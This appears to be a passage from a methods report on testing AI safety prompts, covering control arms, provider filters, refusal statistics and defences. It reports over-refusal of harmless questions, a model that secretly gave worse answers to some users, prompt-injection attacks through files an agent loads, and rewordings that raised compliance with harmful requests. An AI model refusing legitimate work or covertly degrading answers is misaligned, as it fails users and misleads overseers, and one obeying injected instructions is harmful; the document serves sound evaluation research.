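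The wrapper also reduced accuracy on cases with complete information and a known diagnosis. Across 330 pairs of answers, correct diagnoses fell from 80.3% to 50.3%, and abstentions rose from 12.7% to 46.4%. Accuracy fell by 2 points for GPT-5.5, 7 for Claude Opus 4.8, 10 for Grok 4.3 and 58 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The safety measure doesn't reflect this loss, because it counts an unnecessary abstention as safe. In the main comparison, the wrapper's safety benefit on complete cases was only 6.7 points, with a confidence interval that included zero.

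At least for Gemini, the wrapper seems to have made the model more likely to decline in general rather than better at recognising incomplete cases. The accuracy test covered only the standard prompt and the wrapper, so it can't show whether the labels or the advice caused the loss. It also relied on one automated judge, and no physician checked the results.

### What to put in the instruction's place

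An evaluator who removes an instruction from a prompt can put other text in its place or leave the rest of the prompt as it is. Either choice keeps some things the same but introduces a difference of its own.

| Control | What it holds fixed | What new difference it introduces | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain deletion | All the other text | A shorter prompt that may no longer mention the topic | The whole effect of including this text |
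| Neutral replacement | Length and format, roughly | Any effect of the filler | The effect of the content compared with that filler |
| Paraphrase | The meaning, as far as the evaluator can tell | New wording, and often a new length or layout | Whether the effect depends on the exact words |
| Opposite instruction | The topic and the presence of a command | A push in the other direction | How far the content can move the model |

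Simply deleting the sentence suits the shop owner's question, because the real alternative is a prompt without it. The other controls are for people who want to know why the sentence works.

Neutral replacement resembles giving a placebo pill. Evaluators can do something similar inside an application by replacing a component's output with a constant. *SwarmSafe-Delta* (Zhu, 2026) used this method to study messages between AI agents. One agent, the executor, chooses an action after other agents have worked on the task. Zhu generated the message to the executor once and saved it. The executor then received the real message, no message, or an uninformative one in the same format, with everything else unchanged.

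On tasks that the executor could complete safely without help, teams of four agents broke the policy in 21.4% of cases with the real message, 5.0% with the placebo and 1.0% with no message. The real message added 20.3 percentage points compared with no message and 16.4 compared with the placebo, so about four points of the first difference came from receiving any message at all.

The placebo also changed the task completion rate. When the action was permitted, the executor completed the task 55.9% of the time with no message, 65.9% with the placebo and 96.5% with the real message. Some of the apparent safety without a message was therefore inactivity, since an agent that does nothing breaks no rules. Deleting an instruction could likewise make an agent appear safer because it does less.

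An average can also hide opposite effects. In a follow-up that Zhu designed after seeing earlier results, 713 messages recommended checking a prerequisite first and 219 recommended acting directly. Replacing the cautious messages with neutral text of the same word count raised violations from 0 to 39, while replacing the direct ones cut violations from 218 to 21. A long system prompt may also contain some lines that help and others that hurt, and deleting the whole prompt measures only their net effect.

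Truly neutral text is hard to find. Zhu tried several neutral vocabularies on a smaller set of messages, and each gave the same reduction of 18.8 points. But Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Reading Too Much into Context*, found that a neutral passage raised models' preference for remote work by 7.87 points compared with no passage. When the baseline was the neutral passage instead of no passage, the measured effect was smaller for opinions in favour of remote work and larger for opinions in favour of office work, but the gap between the two kinds of opinion stayed the same. Evaluators can guard against a filler that has unexpected effects by testing two or three fillers and plain deletion.

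Long instructions make the matching more difficult. In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) gave models statements about two animal communities. Both had the same ratio of good deeds to bad ones, but one had twice as many statements. On average, the models chose a teammate from the smaller community 15% of the time, compared with 46% for people. To correct this, the researchers added a reminder to consider only proportions, with a three-step procedure and a worked example in which a small group and a large one tie. If the models' choices then change, the command, the procedure or the example could be responsible.

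The reminder also complicates the study's internal measurements. Mai and colleagues found that features of the models' internal activity linked to negative behaviour became 9.0% to 16.7% more active with the reminder, which they interpret as a sign that the models paid more attention to negative evidence. However, the reminder itself includes an instruction to label statements as NEGATIVE, and the measure sums activity over the whole text, so extra words can raise it. They report similar results when they use an average instead of a sum, which should correct for length but not for vocabulary. Filler text with the same length and words, but no advice about proportions, would help with both.

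Paraphrasing an instruction tests whether its effect comes from its meaning or its particular wording. The test also needs an arm without the instruction, because two versions that perform equally well might both have no effect. The evaluator also has to decide what counts as the same meaning. "Avoid discussing toxic gases" resembles the shop's rule but changes its meaning, because it would also stop the assistant from warning a customer not to mix bleach with acid.

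An opposite instruction is a useful control when mentioning a topic may itself have an effect. Zheng and colleagues asked models to choose the cheapest product that met a list of requirements, and showed them reviews of features that weren't on the list. Praise for the wrong product raised the probability of choosing it by 19.24 points, and criticism raised it by 17.10 points. Comparing the two shows that the mention accounted for most of the effect and the opinion for about two points. Someone who compared only criticism with no review might conclude that the criticism had worked as a recommendation.

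However, comparing an instruction with its opposite exaggerates the instruction's effect. In the clinical study, the wrapper and the forced-commitment prompt were 56.9 points apart, but the wrapper was only 14.8 points below the neutral scaffold. Afrasyab therefore treats forced commitment as a bound, not a placebo. The problem is worse with the shop's rule, because "Explain how to make toxic gas if a customer asks" could trigger the provider's filter or the model's safety training, adding a new difference between the arms.

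Whatever filler replaces a deleted instruction, evaluators still need to test cases where the instruction should have no effect. Zheng and colleagues gave models everyday decisions, sometimes after a passage describing failures, which made the models more cautious. A reminder to evaluate the material critically reduced that effect by about 37%. But it also cut the share of less cautious choices from about 43% to 34% when there was no passage to evaluate. The passage appeared to matter less partly because the reminder had already made the models more cautious without it. Zheng and colleagues call the risk of misreading such a result "baseline-induced pseudo-robustness".

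### Deleting a prompt line by line

Developers who want to know which line of a prompt causes some behaviour often delete one line at a time and rerun their tests. This works well when a single line is responsible. Overlapping lines can defeat it. Suppose the shop's prompt contains both the toxic-gas rule and the general rule about requests that could get someone hurt, and the assistant's refusals on 100 harmful requests are as follows (the numbers are invented):

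| Rules in the prompt | Refusals |
|---|---|
| Both | 97 |
| Only the general rule | 96 |
| Only the toxic-gas rule | 96 |
| Neither | 70 |

Deleting either rule alone reduces refusals by one, so each looks nearly useless. A developer who therefore removed both would lose 27 refusals. Conversely, if two lines cause bad behaviour only in combination, deleting either one fixes it, and a developer who tries one first may blame it alone.

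A deletion test therefore shows whether a line is necessary given the rest of the prompt. Adding the same line to a bare prompt shows whether it is enough to produce the behaviour there. The two tests can give different results. For the shop, the toxic-gas rule adds 26 refusals to a prompt with neither rule, but only one to a prompt that already has the general rule.

Chance is a further problem when the prompt is long. Zhu compared three runs of the same 192 prompts, and the chosen action varied between runs for 14 of them. Suppose a developer tests each of 20 lines separately at the usual 5% significance level. Even if no line has an effect, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, provided the tests are independent. It is safer to treat a line found this way as only a possible cause. The developer can then restore the line to see whether the behaviour returns,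 and try a paraphrase and a neutral replacement, all on requests not used in the search.

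## Provider filters that remain active in the control arm

The provider's own filters remain active whether an evaluator deletes a line from the shop's prompt or replaces it with filler. Default filter settings differ so much between providers that "we used the standard API" can describe several different control arms.

### What the providers run by default

According to Google's *Safety settings*, the Gemini API's adjustable filters for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content, dangerous content and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards) are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models. Developers can turn each filter on and set how probable harm must be before it blocks content. Protection against core harms, such as content that endangers children, always stays on. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*, a guide for app developers, also lists protections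 against cyberattacks and dangerous weapons as permanent. A question about toxic gas might therefore trigger a filter even when every adjustable one is off. A blocked request returns an error with a code such as "safety" or "jailbreak".

The guide for app developers describes two settings that let everything through in an adjustable category. OFF disables the filter, so the response has no safety ratings. BLOCK_NONE blocks nothing but still returns a rating of how likely the text is to be harmful. An evaluator who chooses BLOCK_NONE can work out afterwards which requests a stricter setting would have blocked, and still has the model's answers to them.

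Azure's default filter checks prompts and answers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and blocks anything of medium or high severity, according to Open Exam Prep's *2.4 Content Filtering in Azure OpenAI Service*, a study guide from 2026. Customers can change the severity thresholds without approval, but they need approval to turn filters off. In late 2024, only "managed" customers could apply for full control, and no new customers could become managed, according to Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service*. Customers attach filter settings to a deployment, which is their own instance of a hosted model, so an evaluator who runs the two arms on separate deployments should check that the settings match. A blocked prompt produces an error, and a blocked answer arrives with "content_filter" as the finish reason.

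OpenAI's API can return an error with the code "cyber_policy" in response to suspicious cybersecurity traffic. For GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, OpenAI warned that a high volume of risky-looking biology or cybersecurity requests could trigger extra checks on every later request from the account, whatever its subject. If an evaluator sends the risky requests before the harmless ones, these checks could delay or block the harmless ones.

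According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts that the company assesses as higher risk. Researchers in the life sciences can apply for a less restricted service.

Anthropic runs safety classifiers on its current Fable and Opus models and on Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists cybersecurity, biology and help with developing competing AI models among the blocked categories, and a refused response usually includes the category that applied. Vetted security professionals can get classifiers that block less. Anthropic warns that Fable 5 and 5.1 block a large fraction of dual-use biology queries (those with both legitimate and harmful uses) and advises against using these models for professional biology research. These blocks could mask most of the effect of a biology safety instruction.

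Anthropic's category for requests for the model's internal reasoning can also cause confounding, because the wording that triggers it can be in the system prompt. For example, a safety instruction that tells the model to write out its full reasoning about possible harms before it answers could trigger a filter that never fires in the control arm. The evaluator would then credit the extra refusals to careful reasoning.

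In multi-turn tests, a single early block can add several refusals to the evaluator's count. Anthropic tells developers to reset the conversation after a classifier refuses, because continuing without a reset leads to more refusals.

Using Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service doesn't remove these classifiers. AWS documents the same refusal marker and categories, and any guardrails a builder configures on Bedrock are additional. The classifier version may differ between services, though. Anthropic updated its biology classifier on its own services on August 6, 2026, with Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Foundry to follow. For a while, two evaluators testing the same Claude model through different services could have had different filters.

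| Service | Filtering at the start | What the customer can change | Trace of a block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini API (Google) | Core harms only | Can add filters; core protections stay on | Error with a reason code |
| Azure (Microsoft) | Four categories, medium and high severity | Thresholds; switching off needs approval | Error for a prompt, "content_filter" for an answer |
| OpenAI API | Risk classifiers and account checks on covered models | Less restricted access for approved users | Error, delay or missing content |
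| Claude API (Anthropic) | Safety classifiers on current models | Weaker cyber blocking for vetted professionals | "refusal" marker, usually with a category |
| Claude on Bedrock (Amazon) | Anthropic's classifiers | Can add Amazon's guardrails | "refusal" marker, usually with a category |

Evaluation software may rename these traces. Inspect, a testing tool from the UK government's AI Security Institute, records a Claude classifier's refusal as "content_filter", the same label Azure uses for its own filter. An evaluator who combines logs from several tools has to know which labels each one uses.

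### Rewritten prompts and substituted models

Some providers change a request instead of blocking it. Anthropic can add reminders in its chat apps, and Microsoft's *Default content safety policies* listed "prompt transformation" among Azure's defaults in 2024. That list covered both text and image models, and rewriting prompts is common in image generation, so the transformation may not have applied to text requests.

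Sending a request to another model is better documented. In the Claude apps, Anthropic turns on automatic switching by default when a user first selects a Fable model, so that a less capable model can answer a message that a classifier blocks. API customers have to enable this in each request. OpenAI has done something similar in Codex, its coding agent. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, monitors on GPT-5.3-Codex sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, a model with weaker cybersecurity skills.

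Substitution can also affect the two arms unequally. If the safety instruction makes the classifier fire more often, more answers in the treatment arm come from the second model. The evaluator is then comparing one model without the instruction to a mixture of two models with it.

On the Claude API, the response includes the name of the model that answered and a marker at the point of the switch. Some later turns lack the marker because Anthropic remembers for about an hour which model served the conversation after a switch, and can send the next turn straight to that model. No model has refused that turn, so there is no switch to mark. The evaluator can still detect the substitution from the model's name and the usage record, but has to check both on every turn.

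Provider filters are hardest to detect when they degrade answers without notice. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reported in June 2026 that Fable 5 at first gave deliberately worse answers to some users who asked about training frontier models, without telling them. After protests, Anthropic replaced this with a visible switch to Claude Opus 4.8. An evaluator who tested Fable 5 before the change could have mistaken the safeguard for a lack of ability.

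### Dividing interventions between the provider and the application

Researchers found in 2026 that testing a model alone can give different results from testing the full path with its filters. Keeping the full path makes it harder to tell what the safeguard under test contributed, because the provider may have stopped a request before the safeguard could act. Mahato, who studied biology assistants, worked out how to distinguish the provider's blocks from the safeguard's in the records.

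Mahato sent each request to a hosted model with a plain instruction to be helpful. Either the provider refused, or the model returned a draft, which went to a controller, a safeguard that Mahato added to the application. Some controllers looked for particular words and formatting, and others were language models acting as moderators. The controller gave the draft a risk score from 0 to 1 and proposed an action. If the score reached a threshold, the application carried out the action, and otherwise it delivered the draft unchanged. Raising the threshold makes the application more permissive, but requests that the provider refused remain refused at every threshold.

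For each request, let P be 1 if the provider stopped it and 0 if not. Let D be 1 if the request got past the provider and the controller then intervened, and 0 otherwise. The final result I, which is 1 if anything intervened, is:

I = P + (1 − P)D

The formula doesn't count any request twice. If the provider stops the request, P is 1, so the second term is zero and I is 1. If the provider lets it through, P is 0 and I equals D.

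Mahato's measure of success is selectivity, the intervention rate on risky requests minus the rate on matched harmless ones. Writing R for an average over the risky requests and H for an average over the harmless ones, selectivity is R[I] − H[I]. Substituting the formula for I and collecting the terms gives:

S = (R[P] − H[P]) + (R[(1 − P)D] − H[(1 − P)D])

The first bracket is the provider's contribution and the second is the controller's. The controller's contribution can be negative, because a controller that stops only harmless requests makes the service less selective.

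### The provider floor

Applied to legitimate requests alone, the formula gives a lower limit on how many the service stops:

share stopped = H[P] + H[(1 − P)D] ≥ H[P]

Here H is an average over all the legitimate requests in the test. The second term can't fall below zero, so the service always stops at least the share that the provider stops, which is called the provider floor. If the builder will accept interventions on at most 20% of legitimate requests and the provider already stops 30%, no controller or threshold can meet the limit.

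Mahato measured the provider floor on 181 legitimate biology questions. It was 33.1% for Claude Opus 4.8, 32.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and zero for Gemini 3.5 Flash and OpenAI's o4-mini. Mahato also tried six controllers with 22 thresholds each. On the two Claude routes, every combination broke the 20% limit, including the threshold that disabled the controller's valid decisions entirely. Adjusting the controller further would not have fixed this, because the provider floor alone was above the limit.

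The floor can vary slightly with the wording of a request. Mahato presented the same questions as part of a literature review, inside a data field, or with pressure to answer directly. Changes in the provider's behaviour altered 1.5% of the access decisions, so an evaluator comparing two prompts shouldn't assume that P is identical in both arms.

Some controllers did much better without the floor. A moderator based on a Claude model reached a selectivity of 59.6 points on Gemini and 27.7 on o4-mini. It stopped 3.3% of the legitimate questions that Mahato had held back for testing on Gemini, and none on o4-mini. Mahato planned this analysis after seeing the data and treats it as a source of hypotheses. The o4-mini figure is also fragile. It was 57.4 points before Mahato corrected for a larger number of comparisons, which required a higher threshold.

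### Two passing results with one cause

Mahato fixed the rules for Study 2 in August 2026, before collecting any results. The study tested two new routes, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with three controllers each. To pass, a combination needed nearly complete data, an upper confidence bound of at most 20% on interventions in ordinary laboratory tasks, and a lower confidence bound above zero on selectivity. Success required at least two of the six combinations to pass, and exactly two did, both using Opus.

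To measure selectivity, Mahato used 47 sets of prompts, each with a risky and a harmless version of the same topic. The results on Opus were as follows:

| Safeguards counted | Risky prompts stopped, of 47 | Harmless prompts stopped, of 47 | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider alone | 47 | 21 | 55.3 points |
| Provider and word-matching controller | 47 | 21 | 55.3 points |
| Provider and Gemini moderator | 47 | 23 | 51.1 points |

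The provider accounts for 47/47 − 21/47 = 26/47, or 55.3 points. The word-matching controller added nothing. The Gemini moderator stopped two more harmless prompts, which contributed −2/47, or −4.3 points. Both combinations passed because of what happened before either controller ran. Someone looking only at the final actions would have counted both safeguards as successful and ranked the word matcher first.

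The moderator hadn't judged those two harmless prompts to be risky. It had to reply in JSON, a structured data format, and Mahato's rule counted a malformed reply as an intervention if the prompt was harmless and as no intervention if it was risky. Across all the tasks on this route, the moderator received 240 drafts. It answered "allow" 231 times, gave a malformed reply nine times and never chose to intervene. The third controller, a Claude moderator, failed on Opus for a similar reason, with 149 malformed replies, 91 "allow" decisions and no valid interventions. The rule is a reasonable way to test a complete application, which has to do something when its checker fails, but the score combines the moderator's judgement with its ability to produce valid JSON.

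The provider stopped all 47 risky prompts, so neither controller received any. Even a perfect controller could have contributed at most 0.0 points, which is what the word matcher scored. Because the provider's filter completely masked the controllers' effect, the experiment can't show that they were useless or how either would handle a risky draft from Opus.

The Gemini route offers only slightly more evidence. The provider blocked none of the 94 matched prompts, so the controllers could act on all of them. The Gemini moderator added 6.4 points of selectivity and the word matcher added 2.1, but the lower confidence bounds were −12.8 and −17.0, so neither gain is distinguishable from chance.

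Another problem is that Mahato applied the 20% limit only to ordinary laboratory tasks. The two combinations that passed stopped 3.7% and none of these tasks in the final test. The same combinations stopped 49% and 45% of the harmless prompts on sensitive topics, so a researcher with a legitimate question about a pathogen would have been stopped much more often than the pass suggests.

### Testing the harmless prompts directly

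Study 3 applied the 20% limit to the harmless member of each matched pair. Mahato ran 104 new pairs from the public dataset BioCalibrate through Opus 4.5 with the two controllers that had passed.

| Safeguards counted | Risky prompts stopped, of 104 | Harmless prompts stopped, of 104 | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider alone | 92 | 31 | 58.7 points |
| Provider and word-matching controller | 95 | 31 | 61.5 points |
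| Provider and Gemini moderator | 92 | 42 | 48.1 points |

Selectivity stayed high on the new prompts, but both combinations failed. The provider alone had stopped 29.8% of the harmless prompts, so no controller could have met the limit.

This time 12 risky prompts got past the provider. The word matcher stopped three of them and none of the 73 harmless prompts that reached it, which added 2.9 points on these prompts. Three cases are far too few to establish that the controller works. The Gemini moderator subtracted 10.6 points, and all 11 of its additional stops on harmless prompts again came from malformed replies.

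The 104 pairs may also be less independent than they look. BioCalibrate was built from 30 handwritten questions, with a model writing the variants, and its records don't show which of the chosen pairs came from the same original. If many did, the confidence intervals are too narrow. The labels for which prompts deserve a refusal come from the dataset, and no independent experts confirmed them. Mahato planned a further study with a model from another provider, but the service reported that the model didn't exist, and the rules fixed in advance prohibited a replacement.

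### What the split leaves unknown

The 55.3 points show only which layer acted first on the 47 pairs. They don't estimate how far selectivity would fall if the provider removed its filter, because the model might refuse the same prompts itself, or the controllers might catch some of the drafts. The split credits the provider with every request that both layers would have stopped, because its filter runs first.

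The provider's behaviour may also change over time. Mahato ran 120 of the Study 2 prompts three times on each route. On Opus, the visible drafts differed between runs for 58.3% of the prompts, but the provider never changed its decision about whether to stop a draft. This is reassuring for an evaluation that runs both arms close together, but all the runs were collected in about an hour, so they can't show whether the provider would make the same decisions after a filter update.

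The number of interventions also doesn't show what is left in the answer, since a controller may remove a few numbers and leave the dangerous part intact. Mahato hoped to measure this with language models as verifiers, and first tested them on answers in which a program had added or deleted a harmless placeholder sentence. For example, one version might contain an extra sentence about setting an unnamed parameter to an unnamed value, and the verifier would have to score that version higher for exact detail. With the original scoring method, three verifiers got the direction right in 36.1% to 59.4% of valid judgments. None reached the 90% minimum that Mahato had set, so Mahato makes no claim about how much risky content the controllers removed.

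A follow-up with 8,640 judgments helped to explain the failure. Asking about one property at a time raised accuracy by 8.3 points. Asking whether one answer had more, less or the same amount of a property, rather than asking for numerical scores, raised it by 10.8 points. Also requiring the verifier to quote the changed passage lowered accuracy by 22.4 points, largely because two of the three models often failed to follow the more demanding format. As with the moderators, an evaluator could easily have mistaken a formatting problem for poor judgement.

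### Whether the filter or the model refused

Mahato's appendices define a "provider refusal" by its form, so the term doesn't necessarily mean that a filter blocked the request. The software recorded a provider refusal if the response had no visible text and gave refusal as the reason for finishing, or if the service reported that an input filter had acted. When a model declined in ordinary prose, the software treated the reply as a draft and passed it to the controller. Mahato's first script didn't read the field that contained the coded refusals, so Mahato discarded two short runs and started again.

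According to Anthropic's guide to streaming refusals, only classifiers produce refusals with the "refusal" code, so Mahato's provider refusals on Claude would all be filter blocks. Other Anthropic documents make this less certain. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) write in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that a classifier's block and the model's own refusal both return that code, though their guide covers a newer model than those Mahato tested. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Handling stop reasons* explained the code only as Claude declining for safety reasons, which could mean either. Filters probably account for most of the 55.3 points, but the finish code alone can't rule out that the model's training contributed. The category field is worth logging because Bricken and colleagues say it identifies which classifier acted, although Anthropic sometimes leaves it empty.

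The label "provider" is accurate in that the application couldn't reverse these refusals, but it doesn't refer to a single company. The Claude models ran on Google's Vertex AI, and Mahato reached them through an institutional gateway, so the path before the controller included systems from several organisations.

Under this definition, the floors of zero mean only that Gemini 3.5 Flash and o4-mini returned no coded refusals to the 181 legitimate questions. Either model could have declined some of them in prose, and Mahato would have counted those replies as drafts. Part of the gap between 33.1% and zero may therefore come from how each service signals a refusal. For the same reason, the Claude floors could understate how many questions went unanswered.

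Turning off the provider's filters may change a control arm less than an evaluator expects. In a blog post for the software vendor Waxell, Kelly relays OpenAI's results on an internal test of advanced cybersecurity requests. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its standard safeguards and 2.0% after OpenAI removed the system-level cyber guardrails. A specialist version, GPT-5.6-Cyber, completed 95.0%, so Sol's low scores probably reflect trained refusals more than a lack of skill.

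## Safety training that remains in the model

Suppose an evaluator deletes the shop's system prompt and the provider switches off its filters. The assistant will probably still refuse to explain how to make toxic gas, because the model learned to refuse such requests in training, and deleting the prompt doesn't change its weights. How much protection remains depends on the model, so control arms labeled "no system prompt" can be very different from one another.

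In *XSTEST*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to build a weapon in Minecraft, and 200 unsafe questions for contrast. They gave both sets to two open models, each with and without a system prompt that stressed safety. They used Meta's original system prompt for its Llama 2 model and a guardrail prompt for a smaller model from Mistral.

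| Model and prompt | Unsafe questions fully refused | Safe questions fully refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original prompt | 99.5% | 38% |
| Llama 2, no prompt | 97.5% | 14% |
| Mistral, guardrail prompt | 87.5% | 9.6% |
| Mistral, no prompt | 23.5% | 0.8% |

Without its prompt, the Mistral model complied with most of the unsafe questions, including requests for detailed instructions for violent assault. Llama 2 without its prompt still fully refused all but five, which it partly refused. Deleting the prompt lowered the full-refusal rate by 64 percentage points for Mistral and 2 points for Llama 2.

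Llama 2's prompt raised refusals of safe questions by 24 points. It had little room to raise refusals of unsafe questions, because the model refused those even without it. An evaluator who tested only unsafe questions could therefore conclude that the prompt did almost nothing.

Removing the prompt didn't end Llama 2's exaggerated refusals either. It still fully refused 60% of the questions that mention violence in a harmless setting such as a game, and it wouldn't help a user beat their partner at checkers. Röttger and colleagues suspect that safety training made the model oversensitive to certain words.

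The prompts differed in wording and the models in size, so safety training may not explain the whole gap between 64 and 2 points. But the developers treated their models differently. Meta dropped its default prompt after criticism that included an early version of this study. Mistral added a note that its model was intentionally unmoderated and offered the guardrail prompt as an alternative.

### Readier to refuse, or better at choosing what to refuse

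If a prompt makes a model refuse more harmful requests, the model may have become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may simply refuse more of everything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, separates these two changes. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, applied it to refusals. Let H be the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses, and FA (for "false alarms") the share of safe requests that it refuses. Then:

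d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. The first measure, d′, is discriminability, which is zero if the model refuses safe and unsafe requests equally often and grows as the difference between the two rates increases. The second, c, is the criterion, which is lower when the model is more inclined to refuse.

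The Mistral model with its guardrail prompt fully refused 175 of 200 unsafe questions and 24 of 250 safe ones. Because z is infinite at rates of 0% and 100%, Gupta and Tanwisuth add 0.5 to each refusal count and 1 to each total. That gives H = 175.5/201 = 0.873 and FA = 24.5/251 = 0.098, with z-values of 1.14 and −1.30. So d′ is 1.14 + 1.30 = 2.44, and c is −½ (1.14 − 1.30) = 0.08.

Without the prompt, the same calculation gives a d′ of 1.61 and a c of 1.52. The guardrail prompt made this model much more likely to refuse and also better at choosing what to refuse. Llama 2's original prompt moved c from −0.42 to −1.06, which again means more refusals. d′ fell from 2.99 to 2.74, but this could easily be noise, because with rates this close to 100%, changing two of the 200 answers to unsafe questions can shift d′ by about 0.3.

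Gupta and Tanwisuth asked which of the two measures system prompts usually change. They wrote 72 prompts in eight families, each with its own priority, such as answering directly, refusing, asking for clarification or relying on evidence. Each family had three levels of clarity, from a vague "Be safety-first when responding" to explicit rules with a default for uncertain cases, and three wordings at each level. Ten open models responded to 600 unsafe and 250 safe requests under every prompt, and three commercial models responded to far fewer.

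The study reports each factor's influence as a partial eta squared, which is the variation linked to the factor divided by the sum of that variation and the unexplained variation. This measure leaves out variation due to the other factors, so a value of .286 does not mean that prompts account for 29% of all differences. The last two columns show shares of the total variation, which can be calculated from the published figures because every model in the analysis appears under every combination of family and clarity.

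| Factor | Partial eta squared, d′ | Partial eta squared, c | Share of all variation, d′ | Share of all variation, c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | .914 | .942 | 91% | 91% |
| Prompt family | .080 | .286 | 0.7% | 2% |
| Clarity | .014 | .188 | 0.1% | 1% |

In the paper, prompts mainly changed how willing the models were to refuse. All 13 models were more willing to refuse under the refusal prompts than under the prompts that favoured direct answers. Clearer instructions also lowered the criterion without reliably improving discriminability. But willingness to refuse depended far more on the model than on the prompt, so the choice of model matters more than the wording of the prompt when designing a control arm.

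The average criterion was 0.553 under the direct-answer prompts and 0.302 under the refusal prompts. If d′ stays at the study's average of about 2.37, that shift raises refusals of unsafe requests from 74% to 81% and refusals of safe ones from 4% to 7%. Some businesses would accept that tradeoff, but the model would be more cautious without being better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones.

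Some of these results are less reliable than the size of the study suggests. The three commercial models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each received only 28 to 30 requests, and the scoring left out answers that the provider had blocked. Gupta and Tanwisuth repeated the analysis with all 13 models on the same 28 requests and found the same pattern, but only eight of those requests were unsafe. The ranking of the commercial models therefore means little. "Model" covers size, age and design as well as safety training, so the 91% is not an estimate of the effect of safety training.

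The definition of a refusal excludes responses that decline a harmful request and offer a safe alternative, as well as responses that ask what the user means. A prompt that encourages clarifying questions can therefore lower d′ without producing more harmful answers. The main analysis compares prompts with one another and leaves out the condition with no prompt, so it can't show what deleting a prompt would do.

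*The System Prompt Illusion* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared the internal activity of 17 models with and without various system prompts. In the 14 smaller models, prompts that assigned a character noticeably changed activity in about 50% of the layers. Safety instructions changed it in 7%, which was not distinguishable from the 5% for minimal prompts. This result may not explain why safety prompts have such limited effects, because the 100 test questions covered general subjects such as facts and reasoning, which gave a safety instruction little to act on. The same models might react quite differently to the toxic-gas question.

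### When the result has no room to move

The difference between the direct-answer and refusal prompts was about 0.25 on the criterion scale. A shift of that size raises a refusal rate from 50% to 60%, but from 99% to only 99.5%. In a test with 200 harmful requests, the second increase is one extra refusal. Safety training can cause a ceiling effect, by pushing refusals so close to 100% that the rate has almost no room to rise, and a floor effect, by pushing successful attacks so close to zero that the rate has almost no room to fall.

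Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) show in *False Floors* how much of an apparent success can be due to a floor effect. Their paper is mainly about software that chooses which model answers a request, but they also re-analysed published records of attacks that put malicious instructions in a file the AI agent loads. The records cover four defensive settings: asking the user to confirm, denying network access, auditing code before it runs, and reviewing the plan a second time.

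Each setting had a perfect record, with no successful attack in 130 episodes. Without a defence, attacks succeeded in 47% of 360 episodes that covered the same models and scenarios. The comparison looks decisive until the episodes are split by model and attack text:

| Model | Attack text | Defended episodes | Success rate without a defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | v32 | 30 | No episodes to compare |
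| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | v35 | 30 | 98.8% of 80 |
| GPT-5.4 | v39 | 10 | 63.3% of 30 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | v32 | 30 | 0% of 30 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | v35 | 30 | 40.0% of 70 |

Thirty of the defended episodes have no undefended counterpart. In another 30, the attack had never worked on that model even without a defence, so the defence had nothing to prevent. That leaves 70 episodes that could have shown a reduction.

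Even those 70 are not all fair comparisons. Undefended attacks succeeded in 70% of multi-turn episodes and 23% of single-turn ones, and most of the defended episodes were not multi-turn. When Bhatti and Vaddina also matched episodes on whether they were multi-turn, only the 10 with GPT-5.4 remained informative.

Zero successes in 10 episodes is much weaker evidence than zero in 130. If the true success rate is p, then n independent episodes all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper end of a 95% confidence interval is the value of p at which that probability falls to 2.5%:

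p = 1 − 0.025^(1/n)

The formula gives 2.8% for 130 episodes, 5.1% for 70 and 30.8% for 10. So the matched evidence is compatible with a defence that lets through three attacks in ten. The smaller bounds are probably too low, because the episodes rerun a few attacks and are not independent.

The models' own caution may also account for some of the effect attributed to the defences. None of the 520 defended episodes contained a sign of a technical block, such as a refused connection, and the released files don't include software that would enforce the settings. Policy language appeared in the agent's output or the judge's explanation of it in 86 of the defended episodes and in none of the 1,342 undefended ones. Bhatti and Vaddina consider this consistent with agents that read the policy and declined, but don't treat it as proof. If that is what happened, the "no network" setting was effectively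 another instruction, and it might be much less effective for a model with weaker safety training.

A low unsafe rate can come from missing answers as well as from caution. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, on 1,200 harmful prompts. The model produced a final answer to only 64% of them, and 18.3% of those answers were unsafe. Counting the missing answers as safe would lower the rate to 11.7%, even though failing to finish an answer is not a refusal.

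Evaluators can make an effect easier to detect by using requests that the model is less likely to refuse. Latif and colleagues also tested several models on harmful requests from a public benchmark, using 20 rewordings. Claude Opus 4.8 complied with 23% of the original requests and with 59% under the most effective rewording. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, compliance rose from 13% to 92%. A safety instruction could therefore reduce compliance by far more on the reworded requests. But the result would then apply to disguised requests and be weak evidence about the plain ones that most customers send.

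The way evaluators choose the harder requests can also bias the control arm. If they run the control arm once, keep only the requests that the model answered, and reuse those answers as the control, the control arm looks less safe than it is, because some of the answers were chance lapses and the model would refuse those requests on another try. Evaluators can avoid this by running the control arm again on the chosen requests.

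### Guardrails that were present in training

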